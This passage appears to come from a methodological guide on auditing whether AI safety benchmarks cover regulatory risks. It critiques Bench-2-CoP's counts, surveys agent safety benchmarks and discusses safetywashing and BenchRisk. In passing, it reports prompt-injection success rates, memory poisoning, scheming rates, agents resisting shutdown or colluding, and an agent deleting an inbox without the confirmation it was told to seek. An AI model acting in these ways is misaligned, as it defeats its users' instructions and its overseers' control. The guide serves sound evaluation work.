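7. Report the count for every category, including the zeros, along with the error rates from steps 4 and 5.

With only a few hundred questions, people can label them all and skip steps 5 and 6.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) applied a similar procedure to 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Their categories were 13 capabilities and nine propensities that the EU's Code of Practice treats as sources of systemic risk. They did not label questions for the Code's third group of sources, affordances, which arise from how people deploy and use a model.

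### Which benchmarks to include

The team looked through public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies used. They dropped tests of coding and mathematics, chose five of the rest, and added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer benchmark would do better.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Labelled by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 317 |
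| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 160 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 10,962 | 30 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult tasks | 6,511 | 30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions by subject experts | 2,500 | 30 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | 790 | 30 |

Of the six tests, only BBQ and TruthfulQA were designed around a safety problem. A category with no questions in this set may have plenty elsewhere, for example in tests built for AI agents. The team's survey of developers' documents also found a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. It is not among the six, perhaps because its questions are private, and leaving it out makes biological risks look less tested than they were.

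Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that companies also commission confidential evaluations, but they wanted to compare the Code's requirements with the public evidence that developers commonly cite. Their data support the conclusion that these six benchmarks are not enough to show compliance. The data do not support the paper's broader claim that "the evaluation ecosystem" has blind spots, because six mostly general benchmarks cannot represent the whole field.

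### What to count

Counting individual questions gives large benchmarks most of the weight. MMLU supplies 59% of the questions in this study and BBQ another 30%. TruthfulQA was written to catch models stating falsehoods, and 738 of its questions are labeled as hallucination (presenting false information as fact). MMLU has 88,648 questions with the same label, so it counts 120 times as much in that category, although most of its questions test hallucination only incidentally.

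Counting whole benchmarks gives too much weight to small ones, since a benchmark with two questions about hacking would count as much as one with two thousand. Counting tasks is often a reasonable compromise, since MMLU is already divided into 57 subjects and BIG-Bench Hard into 23 tasks. It also reduces the effect of near-copies. If a program generates a thousand questions by changing the names in ten templates, they are not much more informative than ten questions, one from each template.

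Auditors who count the questions in each risk category can also report how many benchmarks those questions came from. In this study, the 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities came from two benchmarks, with 29 from MMLU.

### Rules that separate a topic from a test

Under the labelling rules, the AI model had to assign a category if the question tested it directly, if a correct answer required it, or if it was the question's main concern. The model had to ignore loose connections and general skills such as understanding language. In one of the examples included in the rules, a request to plan a five-year business strategy counts as long-term planning but not as autonomy.

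Another example in the rules, which assigns the question "What are the effects of racial bias in hiring?" to discriminatory bias, is less sound. The question tests knowledge about bias rather than biased behaviour, so a heavily biased model could answer it perfectly. The same confusion affects the results. The study counted 813 questions on misalignment, and Prandi and colleagues found that most of them tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

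Auditors can avoid this by asking whether a model with the problem would tend to answer differently from a model without it. The two would not tend to differ on the hiring question, but they would on a BBQ question that describes two people ambiguously and asks which of them committed a crime.

Hallucination needs a stricter rule for a different reason. Any wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, so almost every exam question could count as a hallucination test. The paper acknowledges that this mixes ignorance with making things up. A narrower rule could count only questions that allow the model to answer that it does not know.

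Short definitions can also exclude relevant questions by accident. The Code's category covers models that replicate themselves, improve themselves or modify their own implementation. The instructions to the AI model shortened this to "self-modification", defined as altering its own code or behaviour. A question about whether a model could copy itself to another computer might not fit that definition, and self-modification is one of the categories in which the study found no questions.

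### Checking the model's labels

Five researchers with backgrounds in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled the sample of 597 questions. They first spent two hours on 20 practice questions to agree on what the categories meant. At least one researcher then labelled each question. For about 120 questions, two or more researchers chose labels independently, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

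The team compared three AI models with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a model each apply a label to 10% of questions. If they chose those questions at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, mostly on questions that neither had labelled. If they actually agree on 95% of questions, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.72.

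Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. These figures are high for such a subjective task, but they are hard to interpret because the paper does not report how well the experts agreed with one another. The model's 0.75 for capabilities would be close to human consistency if the experts' own kappa was 0.78, but far below it if theirs was 0.95. The team also used the same 597 questions to choose the best of three models and to report its score, which probably makes that score slightly too high. Setting aside part of the sample for a final check would avoid this.

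A larger problem is that the sample contained few, if any, questions on the most dangerous capabilities. In the full set, the model classified 31 questions as testing offensive cyber capabilities, 17 as testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and five as testing autonomy. At those rates, about 85% of samples drawn in the same way would contain no questions on any of the three. The 0.75 is an overall figure for 13 capabilities, so it is almost no evidence of how well the model identifies questions on these three.

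That figure probably depends mostly on the common categories. In the full set, 81% of capability labels were for processing multiple modalities, meaning images, sound or video as well as text. Prandi and colleagues call this count misleading, because most of the questions only describe something visual, such as a geometry diagram, in words. A model can therefore agree well with experts on a label that the researchers do not trust.

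Auditors can use experts' time more efficiently by first having the model label every question. The experts then read every question the model put in a rare category, plus a random sample of the rest. Here, a few hours would have been enough for them to read all 79 questions labelled as cyber, CBRN, autonomy, self-reasoning or power-seeking. Checking every question in the rare categories matters because small counts may consist largely of errors. If the model wrongly applied the CBRN label to one question in 10,000, it would produce about 19 false cases, more than the 17 questions it gave that label.

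Reading a few of the questions would also help explain a strange result for Humanity's Last Exam. The model labelled 1,852 of its 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and none from the other five benchmarks. It also labelled 1,852 of the Humanity's Last Exam questions as testing hallucination. The identical counts suggest that the model may have applied the two labels together, though Prandi and colleagues take the harmful-use figure as a sign that the benchmark was ahead of its time. The printed total for this benchmark leaves out the harmful-use labels, so the tables may also contain an error.

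### What the study counted

The table shows some of the results. The last column is the share of each benchmark's questions with that label, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Category | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Multiple modalities | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Harmful use of capabilities | 1,857 | 12.3% |
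| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |

Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

Averaging the shares keeps MMLU from dominating the smaller benchmarks, but it can overstate the coverage of a category that appears in only one. Harmful use averages 12.3% because its share is 74% in Humanity's Last Exam and zero in the other five benchmarks. A reader might wrongly infer from the average that most benchmarks include some questions on harmful use.

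The average shares of all the categories add up to about 136% because one question can have several labels. In Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, hallucination, unreliable performance and harmful use each apply to about 74% of the questions, which adds up to 222%. The paper's abstract calls the figures shares of "regulatory-relevant questions", but the printed averages can be reproduced only by dividing each count by all the questions in the benchmark. Auditors who want shares that add up to 100% can divide by the total number of labels instead, which gives hallucination 49% of the roughly 213,000 labels in the study.

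### Training questions in the totals

Datasets often contain both training questions and test questions. Only the test questions belong in the audit, so auditors should check their totals against the published size of each part.

The study counted 115,700 questions for MMLU, far too many for the test alone. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark with 15,908 questions. The difference of 99,792 is close to the size of an extra training set distributed with MMLU, which *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) puts at 99,800 questions. For CommonsenseQA, the study counted 10,962 questions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"* lists 9,741 questions for training and 1,221 for validation (checking a model during development), which add up to that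 number. The study therefore seems to have counted these and left out the 1,140 test questions.

Together, these training sets make up about 56% of the 194,955 questions. Removing MMLU's would change the study's most prominent result. The other five benchmarks have 18,032 questions labelled as hallucination. Even if all 15,908 of MMLU's own questions had that label, the total would be at most 33,940. The same five benchmarks have 54,465 questions on bias, nearly all from BBQ. Bias would therefore replace hallucination as the category with the most questions. (These figures come from the paper's breakdown by benchmark, which differs slightly from its overall totals.)

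The averaged shares may change less, because they give each benchmark equal weight however many questions it has. The five zeros would not change, because a category with no questions in the larger set has none in any subset of it.

Repeated questions can also inflate a count. AIMS's *MMLU* page, from a Stanford lab, reports 13,937 distinct texts among 14,042 of the benchmark's questions. The difference is less than 1%, and some repeats may have different answer options, so it hardly matters here. It could matter in a collection that combines several benchmarks built from the same source.

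### How manipulation came to look 88% covered

The Code names four systemic risks but does not specify which capabilities and propensities belong to each. Prandi and colleagues decided this themselves by discussing how each risk might come about, then added up the questions.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share reported | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
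| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

Manipulation's total is high because it includes 104,640 questions on hallucination and 56,249 on bias, which were counted because a manipulator might plausibly use convincing falsehoods or exploit stereotypes. But a wrong answer to a history question doesn't show that a model can change anyone's mind. A skilled manipulator might make fewer factual errors, since true statements can mislead people too. The 642 questions that test manipulation more directly make up only 0.3% of the whole set.

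The 88% also adds up labels rather than questions, so a question labelled as both hallucination and bias counts twice. If the team had also decided that unreliable performance contributes to manipulation, the same method would have given 107% coverage.

The other three totals have a similar weakness. More than half of the CBRN total comes from the doubtful harmful-use labels in Humanity's Last Exam, and 96% of the loss-of-control total comes from the misalignment questions, most of which are about moral philosophy. These three smaller totals therefore probably overstate coverage too, which strengthens the study's case that the benchmarks neglect these risks. The weakness does undermine the paper's conclusion that the industry is well equipped to measure risks related to misinformation and stereotyping, at least if readers take those risks to include manipulation.

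A safer rule is to report direct tests of a risk separately from tests of things that might contribute to it, without adding the two counts together. If an auditor needs a single total, it should count each distinct question once.

### What a zero count can show

Suppose experts label a random sample and find nothing in some category. The full set may still contain a few such questions that the sample missed. If a share *p* of the full set belongs to the category, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a convenient approximation known as the rule of three:

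largest plausible share ≈ 3 ÷ sample size

An auditor who found no questions about evading oversight in a sample of 597 could say with 95% confidence only that such questions made up no more than about 0.5% of the full set (3 ÷ 597). In a set of 194,955 questions, that is about 980. To lower this limit to 100, the experts would have to label about 5,850 questions.

The figure is approximate because the sample was stratified, meaning the team drew a set number of questions from each benchmark. They took at least 30 from even the smallest, which left fewer for the largest. The team sampled about 0.27% of the questions in each of MMLU, BBQ and CommonsenseQA, compared with 3.8% in TruthfulQA. If all the missing questions were in MMLU, the limit would be closer to 1,100. The paper also does not publish the experts' counts by category, so the calculation assumes they found none.

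The study's zeros are based on more than the sample, because the AI model labelled every question. Their reliability therefore depends on the model's recall, which is the share of relevant questions it finds. Its overall recall for capabilities was 76%. If its recall were the same for questions about evading oversight, and it missed them independently of one another, a zero would mean that there were probably no more than two such questions. At a recall of 10% there could be 28, and at 1% about 300.

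Nobody knows which figure applies. If the sample contained no questions on evading oversight, the model had no chance to find or miss one. The misses may also not be independent, since a model that applies a category's definition wrongly could miss every example of it. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a significant margin of error. They may well be right, because exam questions and bias tests are unlikely to test self-replication, but that judgement is based on what the benchmarks contain, not on the kappa.

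An auditor could measure recall directly by planting questions. Someone who is not running the labelling writes 30 questions that clearly test the category, in the style of the surrounding benchmarks, and mixes them in. If the model finds 27 of the 30, its recall is probably at least 73%, and finding none among the real questions is good evidence that the benchmarks don't test the category. If it finds only three, the auditor needs to rewrite the definition and repeat the labelling. The planted questions have to vary, because 30 versions of the same idea would amount to a single test. As an easier extra check, people could read every question that contains words such as "oversight", "shut down" or "copy itself", though this will miss questions that describe the behaviour in other words.

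### Porter's alignment index

Auditors sometimes want one number for how closely a set of tests matches a set of priorities. American education researchers faced the same problem when they compared school tests with the standards that pupils were supposed to meet. Andrew Porter's alignment index, from 2002, compares two sets of shares:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the shares)

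The index is 1 if the two sets of shares are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The invented risks A, B and C from the discussion of neglect had 18%, 80% and 2% of the expected damage but 50%, 40% and 10% of the tests. The differences are 32, 40 and 8 percentage points, which add up to 80. Half of that is 40, so the index is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. This means 40% of the tests would have to move to another risk for the shares to match.

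Manipulation accounts for 96.7% of the count across the four EU risks in Prandi and colleagues' totals, compared with 1.9% for CBRN, 0.9% for cyberattack and 0.5% for loss of control. If all four risks deserve equal attention, each should have 25%. The differences from that share add up to about 143 percentage points, and the index is 0.28. Other weights give very different results.

| Manipulation | CBRN | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Index |
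|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.13 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.28 |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.43 |
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.73 |

In every row, the index is just the weight given to manipulation plus about 0.03. An auditor should therefore choose the weights before counting, as with the level of detail in a list of risks.

The counts behind the index also overlap. The 1,353 questions on lawlessness count towards both CBRN and cyberattack, and the 813 on misalignment count towards both manipulation and loss of control. Splitting each group between its two risks would hardly change the index here, because manipulation's total is so large, but it could matter in a set where the totals are more even.

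The index measures how evenly questions are spread across risks, not how many there are. Suppose an auditor kept only questions on the capabilities most specific to each risk: 642 for manipulation, 31 for cyberattack, 17 for CBRN, and 16 for loss of control (covering autonomy and self-reasoning). The total would fall from 177,681 to 706, yet the index would rise to 0.34. A developer could also raise its index by deleting manipulation questions, without learning anything new about the other three risks. The index should therefore always appear next to the counts.

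The index also has no natural pass mark. Fulmer (2011), in *Estimating Critical Values for Strength of Alignment Among Curriculum, Assessments, and Instruction*, noted that educators had no established criteria for how much alignment was enough, and used simulations to estimate critical values. Chance alone can lower the index of a small set of tests. Eight questions drawn at random from a pool divided equally among four risks would average about 0.77, although the full pool would score a perfect 1. An auditor can run the same kind of simulation with the actual number of tests and categories, and treat an index as evidence of imbalance only if it falls well below what random draws produce.

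## Checking whether a covered risk is really tested

A category with nine benchmarks can still be poorly covered if all nine test the same part of the risk in the same way. Coverage can also improve without a new benchmark. For example, engineers at CAISI, NIST's AI centre, added three serious outcomes, including theft of a database, to AgentDojo, a benchmark of whether AI agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in material such as emails. Auditors therefore need to check what the benchmarks test in every category counted as covered.

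### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, did this for agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code or sending email. They found 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour published between April 2023 and March 2026. The table shows how many of them had each of ten risks as a main target. The counts add up to 49 because some benchmarks had two main targets.

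| Risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | An agent carries out a fraud for its user | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | An agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | 5 |
| Tool misuse | An agent emails the wrong person | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | An agent breaks a rule to meet a target | 4 |
| Multi-agent risks | Agents collude | 9 |
| Memory and state | False information enters an agent's memory | 7 |
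| Environment and ecosystem | A household robot injures someone | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | An agent resists shutdown | 6 |
| Privacy | An agent reveals personal data | 6 |
| Robustness and reliability | An agent is safe with one wording and unsafe with another | 0 |

No benchmark was mainly about robustness, although seven touched on it. Li and colleagues also coded each benchmark on six design choices.

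| Design choice | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Agent's surroundings 13, other agents 9, incentives in the task 8, agent's own tendencies 6, user's request 4 |
| Realism | Sandbox 34, container with real tools 4, live websites 1, tools imitated by a language model 1 |
| What the agent may do | Use a fixed set of tools 26, use open-ended tools 7, plan with a lasting memory 6, write text only 1 |
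| Scoring method | Fixed rules 28, AI judge 7, mixture 4, human-written rubric 1 |
| What the scorer looks at | Single actions 16, patterns across scenarios 11, outcome of the whole task 10, underlying disposition 3 |
| Whether it measures usefulness | No 24, separately 12, in a joint score 3, by counting needless refusals 1 |

The risk labels come from one author's reading. Three AI models then checked the labels and flagged fewer than 1% as possible mistakes, but Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates the labels' reliability, because the models started from the existing labels. Some of the design codes are also debatable. For example, AgentDojo counts as one of the four container benchmarks, but the paper's own comparison table describes it as a simulation.

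### Which parts of the risk do the tests reach?

An auditor can list the important parts of a risk before looking at the tests, then match each test to a part. A test should count only if it would expose the problem. In Prandi and colleagues' study, moral philosophy questions were treated as misalignment tests, though they would not expose misalignment.

Li and colleagues' list of multi-agent risks includes collusion, leaks between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Of the nine benchmarks, three dealt with collusion, two with leaks, and four with agents that someone had corrupted or manipulated. None tested how an ordinary mistake by one agent spreads through a group.

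The seven memory benchmarks were even more alike. All of them tested attacks, such as planting false information where an agent will later look it up. None tested whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software summarises its context, the text the model can take into account at one time. When this limited space fills up, the software replaces older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out "ask before deleting anything", the agent may delete things without asking, even if nobody has attacked it.

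Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 post by a user whose agent began deleting their inbox despite having been told to confirm before acting. We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, but any agent that works for long enough will have to summarise. Their search ended in March 2026, so somebody may have built such a test since.

### How realistic is the setting, and what may the agent do?

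A sandbox is an isolated environment, often with invented tools and data. Testing an agent in one is safe and cheap, but the agent may behave differently in a real office network. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic benchmarks find more unsafe behaviour. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers, agents acted unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the figure for the safest agent was 23.9%. The gap may have little to do with realism, because ToolEmu's other agents acted unsafely more often and the two benchmarks used different tasks.

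Results for a single model in two settings are more informative. VentureBeat reported such results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. An auditor who found only the coding test would mark prompt injection as covered and report a perfect score. Auditors should therefore record the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards next to each result.

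An agent's permissions also limit which risks a test can detect. Of the 40 benchmarks, 26 gave agents a fixed set of tools, including all nine multi-agent benchmarks. If an agent can't spend money in a test, for example, the test can't show whether it would misspend it, so a good score may reflect what the testers withheld. Li and colleagues cite a study by Hopman and colleagues in which removing one tool cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of the model's own) from 59% to 3%. The auditor can list the permissions an agent will have in the product and check whether any test grants the same ones.

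### How do the tests score behaviour?

Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 do not measure usefulness, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on them. Some also reward incompetence. AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a clumsy model can score better than a skilled one that is equally willing to comply. A model's score may therefore get worse as its skills improve, even if it is no more willing to carry out harmful requests.

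Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar weakness in R-Judge, which asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The always-"unsafe" program would score only 0.5 if the metric were the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe ones.

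Auditors can check any benchmark by scoring a few dummy models, such as one that always refuses and one that always complies. If a dummy does well, the benchmark needs a second measure before its results can count as evidence of safety.

Scoring also has to cover the places where the failure can occur. In AgentLeak, one of the multi-agent benchmarks, an audit of only the agents' final output would have missed 41.7% of the privacy violations, because the agents also leaked information in messages to each other.

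### Do the tests agree?

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm covers misuse, AgentDojo and InjecAgent both cover prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench covers breaking rules to meet targets. The table shows scores for five of the models, from 0 (safest) to 1 (least safe).

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
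| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

They measured overall agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, they ranked the models on each benchmark and added up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they disagree, the totals are all similar. With *m* benchmarks, *n* models and no ties,

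W = 12*S* ÷ (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W is 1 if every benchmark gives the same ranking and 0 if all the totals are equal. Random rankings average 1 ÷ *m*, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks.

For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10, which corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings. Random rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time (p = 0.94).

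### What does disagreement show?

The result mostly shows that no single one of these scores is a good measure of an agent's overall safety. The benchmarks test three different risks, and a model that refuses to help a fraudster may still fall for a malicious email, so the result doesn't show that any of them is bad. Four benchmarks are also too few to represent the other 36.

Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, so only their results can be checked against each other. InjecAgent barely separates the eleven models, because ten scored 0.00 and Grok scored 0.02. But GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the worst possible score on AgentDojo and the best possible score on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, but this does not explain why the same agents ignored the attacker in InjecAgent.

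The AgentDojo column may be inverted. Li and colleagues calculated it as 1 minus the benchmark's "security" value, but Invariant Labs describes security in AgentDojo as measuring whether an attacker can achieve their goal. If a high value means the attacker succeeded, subtracting it from 1 gives the share of attacks that failed, and the three models that appear worst are the best. Anthropic's much lower figures for Claude Opus 4.6 also suggest an inversion, although its tests were different.

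If tied models share a rank, the published scores give a W of about 0.19 as printed and about 0.56 with the AgentDojo column reversed. The paper may have treated ties differently. Random rankings would rarely reach 0.56, but much of that agreement comes from Grok, which would then be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. Reading a few AgentDojo transcripts would settle whether a higher score in that column means a safer model. Until someone does that, the 0.10 is weak evidence that agent benchmarks disagree.

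Other studies do find disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm on 18 models, and each benchmark ranked the models differently. Their results also show that testing only a few models can be misleading. R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, but the correlation was 0.02 across all 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

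However, tests of the same behaviour can agree. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and another test of whether models comply with harmful requests, though the 95% range was wide (0.17 to 0.97).

The largest comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently, especially for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content. A shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. For example, results on BBQ's gender questions were closer to results on its race questions than to results on other gender benchmarks.

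Desai and colleagues do not take weak agreement between tests as proof that a test is bad, because a risk can have several parts that vary independently. They compare this with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. An auditor should therefore expect agreement only between tests of the same part of a risk. If two such tests disagree, the most likely reasons are differences in setting, permissions or scoring. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tests use different formats.

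### Does the score only measure capability?

A safety score can rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. The title refers to the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score using the first principal component. This is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case about 71%. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

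| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when it does not | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

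The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS correlated more strongly with general capability than two typical capability tests do with each other.

A high correlation with capability means that a better score is poor evidence of separate work on safety. The improvement may still be real, since a more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation, as with sycophancy, suggests that the problem gets worse as models become more capable, which is a good reason to keep testing for it.

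The result can also depend on the scoring formula. Ren and colleagues applied two standard formulas to the same kind of test, which measures how well a model's confidence reflects its chance of being wrong. Scores from one formula had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and scores from the other had a correlation of 0.20.

The correlation test can show that scores on every existing test in a category track capability, in which case those tests provide little separate evidence about the category. It cannot reveal the parts of a risk that nobody tests.

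Later work has both supported and complicated the warning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model could choose John because of either bias or poor reasoning.

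*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed Ren and colleagues' data to compare benchmarks that do not simply follow capability. Many of them had very low correlations with each other, apart from three jailbreak tests. These benchmarks therefore do not seem to measure a single quality called safety.

The correlation also varies with the set of models tested. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Across 40 models it was −0.16, though the difference could be due to chance. An auditor should recalculate the correlation with current models rather than rely on a figure from 2024.

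### Scoring the ways a benchmark can fail

BenchRisk rates benchmarks by how well they guard against misleading their users. McGregor, Lu and colleagues built it by studying 26 benchmarks, in which they identified 57 ways of failing and 196 precautions (*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, 2025). Each way of failing has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case. A benchmark earns points for the risk (severity times likelihood) that its precautions remove.

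For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8. The AILuminate benchmark restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and AILuminate gets 0.56 points. WinoGrande gets no points because it has no such limit.

BenchRisk adds up the points under five headings and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100. Scores were among the lowest for comprehensiveness, the heading closest to coverage, where no benchmark scored above 59. One failure under this heading is defining a task too broadly for the questions to reasonably cover, and 16 of the 26 benchmarks took no precaution against it.

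A benchmark can score higher on comprehensiveness by having a narrower stated scope, so a high score does not mean that it covers much of a risk. RealToxicityPrompts, which tests only for toxic text, scored 59, while AIR-Bench, which covers 314 risks, scored 43. A category could therefore contain several narrow benchmarks with accurately stated scopes and still be thinly covered. BenchRisk is more useful for deciding how far to trust each test than for deciding whether a category has enough tests.

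The scores also depend on judgement. When five of the researchers rated BBQ separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Some of them had also worked on AILuminate, which came first overall. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they studied first.

### Grading a category

The checks lead to one of three grades, which apply to a particular use of a model.

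- **Empty:** no test has the risk as its main or second label.
- **Thin:** tests exist, but at least one important part of the risk has no test that passes the checks on setting, permissions and scoring.
- **Adequate:** every important part has at least one test that passes those checks, and the auditor can explain any disagreement between tests of the same part.

"Adequate" describes the evidence, so a model can fail every test in a category rated adequate. Robustness would be rated thin under this scheme because seven benchmarks touch on it but none has it as a main target.

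Suppose a company wants to use an agent that manages staff email for weeks at a time. Li and colleagues' data on memory and state would give these results.

| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the risk | Seven benchmarks test attacks on memory, and none tests the loss of safety instructions in a summary | Fail |
| Setting | All seven use sandboxes | Fail, unless a sandbox closely copies the company's email system |
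| Permissions | Six are coded as allowing planning with a lasting memory, but two of those test systems that look up documents to answer questions | Partial pass |
| Scoring | Two of the seven also measure usefulness | Partial pass |
| Agreement | The consistency check included none of the seven | Unknown |

The category is graded thin even though it has the second-highest benchmark count of the ten. More benchmarks on planted information would not change the grade. The company would need a test that gives the agent a safety instruction, keeps it working until the software has summarised its context, and checks whether it still follows the instruction. The company should also run the same tasks with enough context space to avoid a summary. If the agent asked before deleting messages in 98 of 100 runs without a summary but only 80 of 100 with one, the summaries would be the likely cause.

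## What developers test and report before release

A developer can skip good public benchmarks for a risk, or test privately for a risk that no public benchmark covers, so an auditor judging a particular model has to find out which tests the developer ran before release. The main source is usually the system card, a document in which the developer describes a new model's safety tests and their results.

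### Reports on social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers and outsiders had published about seven kinds of impact: bias and stereotyping, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 by outsiders and 37 by developers.

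The researchers scored the detail in each report from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias |
| 2 | A concrete result with little explanation, such as a bare benchmark score |
| 3 | Enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context |

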